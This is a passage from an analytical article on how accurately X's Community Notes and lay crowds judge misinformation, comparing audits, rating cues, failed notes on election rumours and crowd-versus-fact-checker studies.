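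If the note denied that the association had issued the warning, then it was true. Such denials are hard to source because organisations do not list the warnings they never gave. The writer could have linked to what the association had actually said about the vaccines, or to a fact-check of the rumour. Instead, the link led to a page on another subject. A rater who already knew that the warning was invented could reasonably have found the note helpful, but one who approved it because the link contained the association's name would have been right by luck.

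The JAMA reviewers would probably have rated such a note as accurate and its source as credible. In HealthNotes, it is one of the 68 approved notes that failed on relevance. The same note can therefore pass one audit and fail the other without either judge making a mistake.

But a false note that accurately repeats a mistake in its source would pass both checks. The share of approved notes that are false could therefore be higher or lower than the 24.8% that failed.

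### Can both results be right?

The audits differ in more than their definitions:

| | JAMA audit | *Beyond the Crowd* |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | COVID-19 vaccines | Health in general |
| Period of the notes | December 2022 to December 2023 | May 2022 to August 2025 |
| Sample | 205 of 657 notes, probably all approved | 634 approved and 634 rejected notes |
| Judge | Reviewers with medical expertise | GPT-4.1, with one passage per source |
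| What a note had to do to pass | Make accurate claims | Cite a relevant source and not distort any source |
| Failures among approved notes | 0.5%, or 2.4% with partially accurate notes | 24.8% |

Sampling error can't explain the gap, since the 95% interval for 24.8% runs from about 21% to 28%. The topic may explain some of it, because claims about diets or health policy are often harder to settle than claims about microchips, and a broader set of notes may contain more errors of every kind. But the results would not conflict even if the topic made no difference.

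If both audits' rates held for the same 1,000 approved notes, about 248 would fail the source checks and at most 27 would be false, using the upper end of the JAMA interval. At least 221 notes would be true but not properly supported by their sources. That number is probably too high, because GPT-4.1 is likely to have failed some faithful notes and vaccine notes may be unusually accurate. Still, the two audits are consistent with approved notes rarely being false but often citing links that don't support them. They don't establish how often approved health notes in general are false, because only the JAMA reviewers judged truth, and only on one topic.

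*GitSearch* reports a small evaluation in which people judged both the accuracy and the source support of the same notes, although the subject was US politics. Two evaluators who knew the field checked approved, human-written notes on 100 posts from May to September 2025. They judged 94% of the notes factually accurate and 87% directly supported by their sources, so at least seven notes were accurate but unsupported. The gap between accuracy and support also appears when people do the judging, but it is much smaller than the comparison between the two health audits would suggest. Dead links may explain part of it, since the evaluators could open the sources of only 91% of the notes.

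Six errors in 100 notes (95% interval roughly 2% to 13%) is a higher rate than the JAMA reviewers found. Political claims leave more room for dispute, so writers could make more errors and people could disagree more about what counts as one. Each evaluator also judged a separate half of the posts, so nobody checked their judgements.

Wack and Warren made a much larger but less direct comparison. They studied 29,294 posts, on all kinds of subjects, that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026. An approved note appeared on 968 of them. Grok judged about 9,800 posts true, and fewer than 2% of these carried a note calling them misleading. Grok and the raters therefore seemed to contradict each other in fewer than 200 cases.

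We can't count these cases as wrong approvals, because Grok judged the posts and not the notes. A post can be literally true and still mislead by leaving something out, in which case the note and Grok's verdict may both be right. Grok also makes mistakes. The researchers had Perplexity's AI system check a sample of Grok's verdicts, and it disagreed with about 16% of the "true" ones. At that rate, the two systems would disagree about more than 1,500 of the 9,800 posts, several times the number on which Grok and the raters seemed to conflict.

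## Which features of a note win helpful ratings

*Beyond the Crowd* attributed the approval of badly sourced health notes to fluent writing but did not measure fluency. Other researchers have measured features of notes and compared them with the notes' ratings.

*COMMUNITYNOTES* compiles the reasons raters ticked when judging notes on about 105,000 posts. They most often said that approved notes were clear, gave important context and addressed the post's claim. Their most common reasons for rejecting a note were that the post didn't need one, that the note missed key points, and that it contained opinion or speculation. They ticked "Incorrect information" much less often, perhaps because few rejected notes contained errors or because raters seldom noticed them. The complaint about missing points may stem more from the difficulty of the claim than from flaws in the note, since Wack and colleagues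 found that raters tend to see notes on hard-to-check claims as incomplete even when the notes are accurate and well sourced.

Raters can find a note helpful even if it doesn't correct anything. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, reviewed 6,519 notes that raters had found helpful and that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the US midterm elections. About a quarter, 1,669 notes, concerned US politics, and some of these debunked claims by politicians. But many notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of a fact-check.

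Such notes complicate accuracy audits, because an opinion is neither correct nor incorrect, and a true but irrelevant fact counts as a correct approval.

### Sources

The feature most strongly associated with helpful votes on X is a link to an outside source. Solovev and Pröllochs (2025), in *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*, analysed 2.8 million ratings of 41,128 notes from October 2022 to June 2023. The odds of a helpful vote were 2.70 times as high for notes with a link, holding constant the note's other features and various details of the post and its author. If a note without a link got helpful votes from 40% of raters, a similar note with a link would be expected to get them from about 64%.

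About 89% of the notes had a link, so this cue mostly counts against the few that didn't. Notes with several links had slightly better ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) also found that human-written notes with more citations scored higher, but it found almost no such association for AI-written notes. Extra citations may be a sign of care or knowledge among human writers, since we might expect the same pattern for both kinds of notes if raters were simply impressed by the number of citations.

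Solovev and Pröllochs also compared types of source, using notes whose links had a published rating for political bias:

| Note links to | Odds of a helpful vote, compared with similar notes that don't |
|---|---|
| Professional fact-checkers | 41% higher |
| Social media posts | 39% higher |
| Public authorities | 20% higher |
| Media outlets | 17% higher |
| Encyclopedias | 2% lower |
| Scientific literature | 12% lower |

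The medical reviewers in the JAMA audit gave peer-reviewed studies their top credibility grade, but scientific literature ranks last here. Raters aren't necessarily making a mistake. A link to the original post can show within seconds that a photograph is five years old, while a journal article takes longer to read and may not settle the question. Notes that cite journal articles probably also address harder claims.

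Notes that linked to politically biased sources were rated less helpful. The odds of a helpful vote were about 7% lower for notes linking to highly biased sites than for notes linking to sites with little bias, which is roughly the difference between 48% and 50% of votes. Ratings were lower for sources that leaned either way, and slightly more so for left-leaning ones. Solovev and Pröllochs conclude that the rating system penalises one-sidedness. The direction of the results supports them, but the difference is tiny compared with that between notes with and without a link. A site's political bias is also a poor guide to whether a given page supports the note, as the bus note's link to the fire service illustrates.

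These results are about individual votes, and a note can collect many favourable votes without satisfying the bridging algorithm. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues studied notes' final status instead in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025). They classified the links in 664,000 English-language notes written up to January 2025, after removing notes that defended a post and notes about adverts, spam or phishing. Links to professional fact-checkers appeared in 7% of the notes with "helpful" status and 1% of those with "not helpful" status.

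Across all languages and before any filtering, X had rated 135,000 notes helpful and 51,000 not helpful. If the notes left after filtering split in the same proportion, then among those with a final verdict, about 95% of notes that linked to a fact-checker were rated helpful, compared with 71% of notes that didn't. But these links can't explain most helpful ratings, because 93% of the notes rated helpful didn't have one.

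Borenstein and colleagues also examined individual ratings of 20,000 notes, half with a link to a fact-checker and half without, each rated by at least 50 people. Notes with these links generally received better ratings. Raters were more likely to tick that these notes had good sources, but also more likely to tick that their sources were missing or unreliable. One note that drew this complaint consisted of the word "unfounded" and a link to the fact-checking site Snopes. Another said that mRNA vaccines do not cause cancer and linked to FactCheck.org.

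The same link can therefore make a note seem more helpful to some raters and less helpful to others. Politics is a likely reason, since many Republicans think fact-checkers favour one side. A link that appealed to only one side would do little to raise a note's score under the bridging algorithm.

Notes that link to fact-checkers might be rated helpful even without the link, because of the claims they address. Professionals have already investigated these claims, so the evidence is often easy to find. Borenstein and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify 8,000 approved notes, half of which cited a fact-checker. Of the notes that cited one, 44% concerned conspiracy theories or other broad false narratives, compared with 22% of the rest. Raters may have approved many of the notes about these narratives because they already knew the posts were false.

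### Rhetoric

In *Truth with a Twist*, Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva (2026) tested whether persuasive language earns notes higher helpfulness ratings, as it should if raters respond mainly to style. They used a machine-learning classifier to detect 23 persuasion techniques, such as exaggeration, name-calling and appeals to fear, in about two million notes in 72 languages. They scored each rating from 1 ("not helpful") to 3 ("helpful") and averaged the scores for each note.

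The number of techniques in a note had almost no relationship with its average rating. The rank correlation was about 0.039, which means the number of techniques accounts for about 0.15% of the variation in how the notes ranked. Even this slight association may come from length, since longer notes have room for more techniques and Solovev and Pröllochs found that longer notes got slightly better ratings.

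Particular techniques had stronger associations with ratings, some positive and some negative. Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva measured these with Cliff's delta, which compares notes that use a technique with notes that don't. For a randomly chosen note from each group, delta is the chance that the note with the technique has the higher rating minus the chance that it has the lower one.

| Technique | Cliff's delta |
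|---|---|
| Oversimplifying consequences | 0.255 |
| Oversimplifying causes | 0.115 |
| Accusing the other side of hypocrisy | 0.114 |
| Vagueness or obfuscation | 0.085 |
| Loaded language | 0.041 |
| Appeal to authority | −0.005 (not significant) |
| Straw man | −0.068 |
| Guilt by association | −0.088 |
| Flag waving | −0.142 |

Ignoring ties, a delta of 0.255 means the note that oversimplifies consequences would have the higher rating about 63% of the time. For flag waving (appealing to patriotism), the figure is about 43%.

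These results suggest that raters do not reward persuasive language in general. They seem to dislike some kinds of rhetoric, particularly patriotic appeals and guilt by association. They are less wary of simple stories about causes and consequences, which could lead them to rate incorrect notes as helpful, because a simple explanation is easy to follow whether or not it is true.

But the study measured ratings, not accuracy, and did not control for topic when comparing techniques. Oversimplifying consequences usually means claiming that one step will lead to a chain of bad results. A scam warning such as "If you connect your wallet to this site, you will lose your money" has a similar form, so a classifier might label it as oversimplification even when it is accurate. Such warnings could account for some of the association, although Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva did not test this.

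The available measures of readability give little support to the explanation in *Beyond the Crowd*, though it could still be right, because fluency differs from persuasion. Solovev and Pröllochs found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the complexity of a note's language was associated with only 3% lower odds of a helpful vote. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* tested length, citations, readability, emotional tone and toxicity, and only citations and toxicity significantly predicted ratings. Readability formulas rely mostly on word and sentence length, so they could miss much of what makes writing seem polished.

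### Confidence

None of these studies measured how confident a note sounds. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, people reported fewer errors in confident explanations than in hedged ones. In experiments on human advisers, this effect depended on whether people could find out that the adviser was wrong.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) asked people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. Each participant then received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body, and could revise the estimate. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure of their answers, and unsure ones 30%. Accuracy varied separately. For the first five photographs, an adviser was either always right or always off by two to four ten-pound bands.

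In the first experiment, all 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. Confidence raised the credibility of advisers who were right from 3.67 to 4.00 on a five-point scale, and lowered the credibility of those who were wrong from 2.84 to 2.23.

The second experiment, with 377 participants, varied access to feedback. Some participants learned after each photograph how accurate the advice had been, some never did, and some could find out by giving up one ticket in a cash-prize lottery. The researchers measured persuasion by how far participants moved from their own estimate towards the adviser's, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

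| Feedback on accuracy | Persuasion by confident advisers | Persuasion by unsure advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Cost one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference between confident and unsure advisers was not statistically significant when feedback was free, but it was in the other two conditions. Participants who got no feedback also found accurate and inaccurate advisers about equally credible. This is unsurprising, because they had no way to tell which advisers were accurate, and an adviser who claims to be 95% sure normally deserves more weight than one who claims to be 30% sure.

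When participants had to spend a ticket to get feedback, they bought it only 22% of the time. Of those with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Confidence made people more willing to follow advice and less likely to discover that it was wrong. Among participants who bought feedback, confident and unsure advisers were equally persuasive, but these participants chose to check, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

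*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney et al., 2007) reported two experiments on courtroom testimony that found a similar reversal when errors came to light. According to Jarrett's *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), 48 students in the first experiment each read one of four versions of a transcript. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt, but less credible when the witness turned out to be wrong about when a thief had left a room. In the second experiment, 103 participants compared a confident and an uncertain witness who disagreed about a car accident. They initially favoured the confident witness, then switched after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

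MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain this pattern in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (2008). Without other information, people assume that confidence is a good guide to whether somebody is right. Once they have evidence of how well someone's confidence matches their accuracy, they rely on that instead.

Raters on X rarely have such evidence, and because checking a note takes effort, they are in a similar position to the participants who had to pay for feedback. We would therefore expect raters to check confident notes less and, when those notes are wrong, to approve of them more than they should. The effect may be smaller than in the experiments, because notes seldom state a percentage, and many are so short and direct that they all sound fairly confident.

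### Why a good cue can still produce wrong approvals

Notes with links may be rated helpful for reasons other than the links. Writers who include links may choose clearer cases and know more about them, and Solovev and Pröllochs acknowledge that factors they could not control for may have influenced the ratings. Li and Aral isolated the effect of links, but their participants were judging AI search answers rather than notes. Even if links sway raters, they can also be a valid sign that a note is correct.

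Suppose 90% of 500 correct notes and 70% of 500 wrong notes contain links. Raters never open the links, but they approve 70% of the notes with links and 46% of the notes without them. The odds ratio is about 2.7, close to the actual estimate.

| | Correct notes approved | Wrong notes approved |
|---|---|---|
| With a link | 315 of 450 | 245 of 350 |
| Without a link | 23 of 50 | 69 of 150 |
| **Total** | **338 of 500** | **314 of 500** |

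Among approved notes, 56% of those with a link are correct, compared with 25% of those without. But raters who rely on links still do little better than chance, since about 48% of the notes they approve are wrong, compared with 50% of all notes. Most of the wrong notes they approve have links.

More careful raters could produce the same association between links and approval. Suppose they also approved 560 notes with links and 92 without, but checked the claims and approved all 500 correct notes. Only 152 of their 652 approvals would then be wrong, fewer than half as many as before. A researcher with only the links and the votes could not tell the two groups apart.

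## Accurate notes that raters did not approve

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, analysed 437,396 notes proposed from November 2022 to July 2024 and found that X had shown readers only 10% of them. We can't assume the other 90% were wrongly rejected, because many may have been false, unnecessary or no better than another note on the same post.

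A correct note can fail because raters disagree about it, too few people rate it, or an organised group votes it down. X's labels don't distinguish between these causes, since any of them can leave a note at "Needs More Ratings".

### Disagreement about elections

In *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online hate and disinformation, examined notes from the run-up to the 2024 US presidential election. Its researchers searched notes written between January and August 2024 for words about voting and kept posts whose notes had at least 150 ratings in total. Among these, they identified 283 English-language posts about the election that independent fact-checkers had found false or misleading.

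The researchers called a note accurate if it explained what was wrong with the post, linked to a fact-check from a reputable source and agreed with an independent fact-check. On 209 of the 283 posts, at least one proposed note met these criteria, but X showed no note. Raters had judged only one of these notes "Not Helpful", and the rest still had the status "Needs More Ratings". Given the 150-rating minimum, a general shortage of raters probably doesn't explain this, and disagreement among raters is the most plausible explanation.

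The center's headline figure, that 74% of accurate notes went unseen, is actually a share of posts (209 of 283). Another 20 posts showed a note, and the center does not account for the remaining 54. If those 54 had no accurate note and the 20 visible notes were all accurate, then 209 of the 229 posts with an accurate note did not show one, which is 91% rather than 74%.

Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, though. The sample includes a post calling voting machines and postal ballots "too risky" and one by Elon Musk, X's owner, saying that the Democratic Party's goal is "to import voters". A rater could accept every fact in a note on either post and still think that an opinion, or an accusation about motives, doesn't need a fact-check. A correct note turned down for that reason would still count as a wrong rejection.

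That excuse does not apply to a rumour about the Los Angeles mayoral primary of June 2026. Posts on X claimed that an update of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. DiResta (2026) explains in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that the Associated Press's automated feed had added votes for one group of candidates and then, a minute later, votes for the group that included Pratt. Somebody took a screenshot between the two updates. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across both, more than either of his main rivals. Poynter, a journalism organisation, also traced the rumour to the lag, and the Trump administration's US attorney in Los Angeles called the claim false.

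DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several cycles, found 60 notes on 29 posts that spread the claim. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the rumour, but raters approved none of them. NoteTracker, a tool from Toronto Metropolitan University that distinguishes notes with too few ratings from deadlocked ones, classified nearly all of them as deadlocked ("No Consensus").

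DiResta concludes that, under the bridging algorithm, a political camp with a strong motive to believe a claim can in effect veto its correction. But a note can also miss approval because few people in one camp rate it, and DiResta acknowledges that the people who rate a note tend to be those who saw the post. The posts had millions of views, so it seems unlikely that one camp was completely absent. Comparing the average ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale would show whether either side had voted the notes down.

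The 51 failures also all concern one rumour in one week, so they aren't 51 independent cases. DiResta chose that rumour because the notes on it had failed. The case shows that raters can deadlock over a claim that public records settle, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Raters also withheld approval from inaccurate notes. Eight of the 60 notes supported the rumour, some only by reporting that Grok had said it was true. X's Collaborative Note tool, which uses AI to draft notes that experienced contributors can edit, also made a mistake. On a post with 2.9 million views, it wrote that the results showed a batch in which Pratt had gained no votes while others had, and cited NBC News and Wikipedia. The tool had confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites briefly displayed, but it had not checked the key claim, that the county had counted such a batch. A rater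 who compared the draft with the screenshot would have found that they matched. The tool later corrected the note, but raters approved neither version.

### Notes that appear and then disappear

A note can lose its approval, because the algorithm recalculates its score as new ratings arrive. Of the 43,782 notes that X showed in the data from Chuai and colleagues, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost approval and disappeared. The odds of disappearing were about 18% higher for notes on political posts than for notes on other posts, and about 31% lower for notes on science posts.

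To find out why, the researchers compared ratings in the four hours before and after each note first appeared. They used past ratings to identify raters who usually agreed with the note's writer and raters who usually disagreed. For each group, they calculated the number of "helpful" ratings minus the number of "not helpful" ones in each 15-minute period. The table shows how this difference changed as soon as the note appeared.

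| Raters | Notes that stayed up | Notes that later disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Usually agree with the writer | +0.087 | +0.298 |
| Neither | +0.070 | +0.287 |
| Usually disagree with the writer | −0.011 | −0.083 |

Most people who rated the notes after they appeared liked them, especially the notes that later disappeared. Under a simple majority vote, these ratings would have strengthened those notes' position. But the bridging algorithm attributes one-sided support to a note's viewpoint rather than its helpfulness, so more praise from the writer's side does little to offset new opposition from the other. Raters who usually disagreed with the writer supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in this period. When the researchers reran the algorithm without those ratings, the scores of the notes that had disappeared rose the most.

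Removing a note's most likely critics should raise its score, so the rerun shows that these raters affected the result but not that they were wrong. Chuai and colleagues think poor quality probably doesn't explain most of the disappearances, because earlier research found that the algorithm selects accurate notes, but they did not check the accuracy of the notes in their own data. Publication also brings in readers with a reason to look for faults. If X showed the bus note, a supporter of electric buses might be the first person to open its link, and X would be right to stop showing the note.

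Raters who usually disagreed with the writer turned against notes that cited high-quality websites. This supports the researchers' interpretation, because we wouldn't expect it if raters were mainly reacting to bad sources. But a good website may not support the note that cites it, as the health audit of sources found. Without an accuracy check, we can't say how many of the 13,202 disappearances were wrong rejections and how many corrected a wrong approval.

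The rate may also have changed since July 2024, when the data end. X's documentation from March 2025 describes a holding period for notes that seem likely to lose their status.

### Claims that take effort to check

The vaccine study by Wack and colleagues, which linked harder claims to fewer public notes, suggests that raters neglect some notes for lack of effort. Politics cannot explain why they would neglect a note they have no objection to. The study covered 2,250 posts from January 2024 to June 2025, each with at least one proposed note calling it misleading. For each post, two of the 382 survey participants rated how hard the claim would be to fact-check, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), without seeing the notes.

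Posts that participants judged easiest to check had an approved note 9.3% of the time, compared with 5.0% for those they judged hardest. Claims that were harder to check also tended to be more believable. Posts that scored high on both difficulty and believability, and so were the most likely to mislead people, had an approved note only 4.6% of the time.

Contributors proposed about as many notes on hard claims as on easy ones, but fewer people rated them. For each step up the difficulty scale, the leading note on a post received about 6.5 fewer ratings, compared with an average of 69. Most of the drop was in "helpful" ratings. Raters were no more likely to tick "Incorrect information" for notes on hard claims, which suggests that they were skipping these notes rather than disputing their facts.

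Notes on easy claims may also have more ratings partly because X showed more of them publicly. Chuai and colleagues found that the number of ratings jumped by 39% when a note appeared in public. This effect probably explains only a small part of the difference. To explain all of it, shown notes would need several hundred more ratings than other notes, but the average shown note in their data had only about 183 in total.

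The study is observational, and hard claims may differ from easy ones in ways that the researchers did not measure. They controlled for each post's likes and reposts and for its author's follower count. But notes on harder claims had slightly fewer links, and raters tend to prefer notes with more links. Some raters may also have skipped a note because they knew they couldn't judge it. A careful rater should do this, but in the data it looks the same as laziness.

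The measure of difficulty is also weak. Agreement between participants was 0.075, where 1 is perfect agreement. Only about 7.5% of the variation in scores came from differences between posts, and the rest came from differences between participants and from chance. Averaging two scores would raise reliability to only about 14%.

Wack and colleagues point out that random error of this kind hides part of a real relationship, so the true effect of difficulty may be larger than they measured. This holds if the error is random, but with so little agreement it is hard to know what the scores represent. The best sign that they reflect real difficulty is that an automated fact-checking system took longer on the posts participants found harder, averaging 77 seconds for the hardest group and 66 for the easiest.

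Some of the failed notes may not have deserved approval. The same system, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, classified about 17% of the posts as true. A note calling a true post misleading may well be wrong. Harder posts were no more likely to be true than easy ones, so true posts don't explain the difference between them. The system checked the posts, not the notes, so we don't know how many accurate notes failed.

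Difficulty also explains only a small part of the overall failure rate. X showed a note on 155 of the 2,250 posts, or 6.9%. If X had shown notes on all posts as often as it did on the easiest ones, about 209 posts would have had a visible note, and more than 2,000 still would not. Even if the true effect were several times larger than the measured one, it would leave most of these failures unexplained.

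### Asking followers to vote a note down

Simulations suggest that a coordinated minority could suppress accurate notes, and people have tried. *Get Noted* (2025), an article by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes one attempt. An account called Shadow of Ezra had posted on X that former First Lady Jacqueline Kennedy used "vitamin B" as a code for methamphetamine in a recorded phone call. The same day, a contributor proposed a note rebutting the claim, and it won approval about three hours later. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note "not helpful". After about a day, the note lost its approved status and disappeared.

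The timing is suggestive, but nearly a third of shown notes disappear anyway. We also don't know how many subscribers were Community Notes contributors, the only people who can vote. A small number might be enough, since a few dozen very active raters can decide whether a note stays visible.

The Tow Center found at least 20 similar appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel, but CJR does not report what happened to the notes they targeted. If all 21 notes had been visible when the appeals were made, we would expect about six to disappear even without a campaign. A much higher number would be good evidence that the appeals worked, especially if similar untargeted notes stayed up.

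Organised voting is also hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement. A subscriber who follows the link from Telegram may sincerely believe the post and dislike the note. Chuai and colleagues say they cannot separate partisan disagreement from coordination in their data, so some of the opposition they measured could have come from campaigns like this one.

### Posts without a note

In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the credibility of news sites, said Community Notes had failed to flag "93.1% of false claims" about the US midterm elections. The figure can't be a share of separate claims, because NewsGuard was tracking 27 of them and no whole number out of 27 gives 93.1%.

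The 93% figure must be a share of posts. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that 13 posts carried a note, so NewsGuard must have looked at 188 or 189 posts in all. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) also describes the figure as a share of sampled posts. It reports that posts spreading 23 of the 27 claims went unflagged, which would give 85% if counted by claim.

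It is unclear how NewsGuard chose the posts. Its election tracker listed 382 appearances of the 27 claims on 12 platforms, 55% of them on X, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). That is about 210 on X, around 20 more than the 93.1% figure implies.

Whichever denominator we use, NewsGuard's figure measures coverage, the share of false posts that carry a visible note. A post can lack a visible note because nobody proposed one, because the proposed notes were bad, or because raters didn't approve a good one. Only the last is a wrong rejection. By coincidence, 93.1% of the posts in Wack and colleagues' vaccine study also lacked an approved note. Contributors had proposed a note on every one of those posts, but the news reports don't give the number of NewsGuard's posts that had a proposed note, so the two percentages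 may reflect very different amounts of work by writers and raters.

### Is this the price of trust?

A defender of Community Notes could accept all of these failures and reply that withholding contested notes is necessary for trust across parties. If X showed every accurate note that one side rejects, people on that side might stop believing the notes they now accept. DiResta, who counted the failed Los Angeles notes, agrees in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that people who distrust institutions can see a crowdsourced correction as legitimate, and that the consensus rule adds to this legitimacy.

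The rule also keeps false notes from readers. In Los Angeles, it withheld the eight notes that supported the rumour as well as the 51 that debunked it. Under a simple majority vote, either set could have appeared, depending on which side had more raters.

The rule's effect on trust is less certain. Twitter's researchers found that readers responded better to notes chosen by the bridging algorithm than to those chosen by the old 84% rule. But they did not test whether seeing a contested note makes people trust other notes less, and the defence of the rule depends on that effect. X could test it by showing a random group of users contested notes, marked as contested, and measuring whether those users became less willing to believe other notes.

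The approval rule is also most likely to withhold notes on the subjects that divide people most, and trust in Community Notes helps readers only where a note appears. Readers can't see notes that are waiting for approval, so a false post with several accurate corrections pending looks the same to them as a post that nobody has questioned.

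## Lay crowds asked whether news stories are true

Some researchers have asked ordinary people whether a news story is accurate, rather than asking about helpfulness as X does, and compared their answers with professional fact-checkers' verdicts. If crowds judge accuracy well, they could take over some work from a shrinking profession. In *2026 census*, Ryan (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects, down from a peak of 464 in 2024.

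### A small crowd against three fact-checkers

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, reported the most favourable result. Facebook gave them links to 796 articles, chosen by software that favoured widely shared stories, civic and health topics, and stories likely to be misleading. The researchers dropped dead links and articles whose headline and opening lines made no factual claim, then drew 207 of the rest at random.

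Researchers recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person judged 20 articles from their headlines and opening lines, spending about 36 seconds on each. Half of the participants also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles online.

The three fact-checkers often disagreed. They all gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, and each gave a different one on 8.7%. On a more detailed accuracy score, the average correlation between two fact-checkers was 0.62, which the researchers used as their benchmark. When lay raters could see the publisher, the average score of eight raters correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly below the benchmark. With 22 raters, the correlation was 0.66, significantly above the benchmark.

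The crowd also did fairly well at telling true articles from the rest. Given one article that most fact-checkers called true and one that they didn't, a crowd of 26 raters scored the true one higher 86% of the time. When the crowd classified articles as true or not, it was right for 82.6% of those on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74.2% of the others. Individual raters were much less reliable, and Allen and colleagues warn that they often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well.

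### Which errors averaging removes

*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) describes a rater's judgement as the sum of three parts: the truth about the article, an error that the rater's whole group makes on that article, and the rater's own error. Averaging the group's judgements removes only the raters' individual errors.

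Suppose a false article should score 2 on an accuracy scale from 1 to 7. Five raters first judge it with only their individual errors affecting their scores. They then judge it on a website that imitates a respected newspaper, which raises every score by two points.

| | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Individual errors only | 1, 4, 1, 3, 1 | 2 |
| Individual errors plus a shared error of 2 | 3, 6, 3, 5, 3 | 4 |

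If individual errors are independent with standard deviation σ, and the shared error is *b*, the typical error of an average of *n* ratings is √(*b*² + σ²/*n*). With σ at 1.5 and no shared error, going from one rater to 25 cuts the typical error from 1.5 to 0.3. With a shared error of 2, the typical error only falls from 2.5 to 2.02, and no number of extra raters will bring it below 2.

An error that raters share is harmful mainly when it raises the scores of false articles in particular, for example when those articles appear in a convincing imitation of a newspaper. An error that affected every article equally would do little harm, because the true articles would still score higher than the false ones.

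Political bias is easier to deal with. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 67 experimental papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People were considerably more sceptical of news that went against their politics, but the paper found no evidence that they were worse at telling true from false in news that suited their politics. In a crowd with equal numbers from each side, one side's excessive doubt about an article should largely offset the other side's excessive trust. Allen and colleagues balanced their crowds this way. Balancing does not remove errors that both sides make, and neither does the bridging score on X.

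Averaging also requires raters who individually do better than chance. Pfänder and Altay found that they do, with people rating true news 1.12 standard deviations higher than false news. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a random rating of a true story will exceed a random rating of a false one about 79% of the time. People were also better at recognising false stories than true ones, so they may reject true stories more often than they accept false ones. But fact-checkers had already debunked the false stories, and stories in experiments can be unusually easy to judge. Allen and colleagues' crowd did substantially better on headlines that researchers had picked than on Facebook's articles.

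Some raters are more useful than others, but the difference matters less in large groups. In Allen and colleagues' study, Democrats, people who knew more about politics and people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled*, a summary of a meta-analysis of 31 US studies, lists older adults, Democrats and analytical thinkers as better at distinguishing true from false news. In Allen and colleagues' study, however, crowds of 26 drawn only from the better raters did not significantly outperform mixed crowds. Choosing better raters mainly allowed smaller crowds to reach the same level.

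The result for Democrats has another possible explanation. In Resnick and colleagues' study, four liberal raters who had done no research could predict a journalist's ratings as well as another journalist could, while 18 conservatives could not. Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell whether conservatives made more mistakes or liberals and journalists shared a bias. If there was a shared bias, agreement with journalists would overstate how correct the liberals were.

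### Was the crowd really as good as a fact-checker?

Resnick and colleagues found a problem with the benchmark in Allen and colleagues' study. Allen's team compared the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared each fact-checker with only one other. An average of three is easier to predict because some of their errors cancel out.

A fairer benchmark is how well a fourth fact-checker's ratings would correlate with the average of the three. If the fourth agreed with each of them as well as they agreed with one another, the correlation would be 0.62/√((1 + 2 × 0.62)/3), or about 0.72, which is higher than the 0.66 for 22 raters. Resnick and colleagues also concluded, from data in the appendix to Allen and colleagues' paper, that the crowd did slightly worse than one fact-checker when compared on equal terms. The crowd's result is still impressive for people who had seen only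 a headline and a few lines.

### Stories less than three days old

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) were less optimistic in *Moderating with the Mob*. They selected 135 popular articles from low-quality news sites on the left, on the right and with no clear leaning, and collected 12,883 judgements within 72 hours of publication. About 90 Americans and a panel of six professional fact-checkers judged each article, according to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time*, a summary by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics.

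The researchers simulated crowds of up to 25 people and counted how often they matched the fact-checkers' most common verdict. Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021) reports that random and politically balanced crowds did so on fewer than 63% of articles, while crowds with high political knowledge reached 64%. A single fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers' most common verdict on 72.8%. The best machine-learning methods for combining people's answers reached 68%, against a benchmark of 69.4% for the articles in that test.

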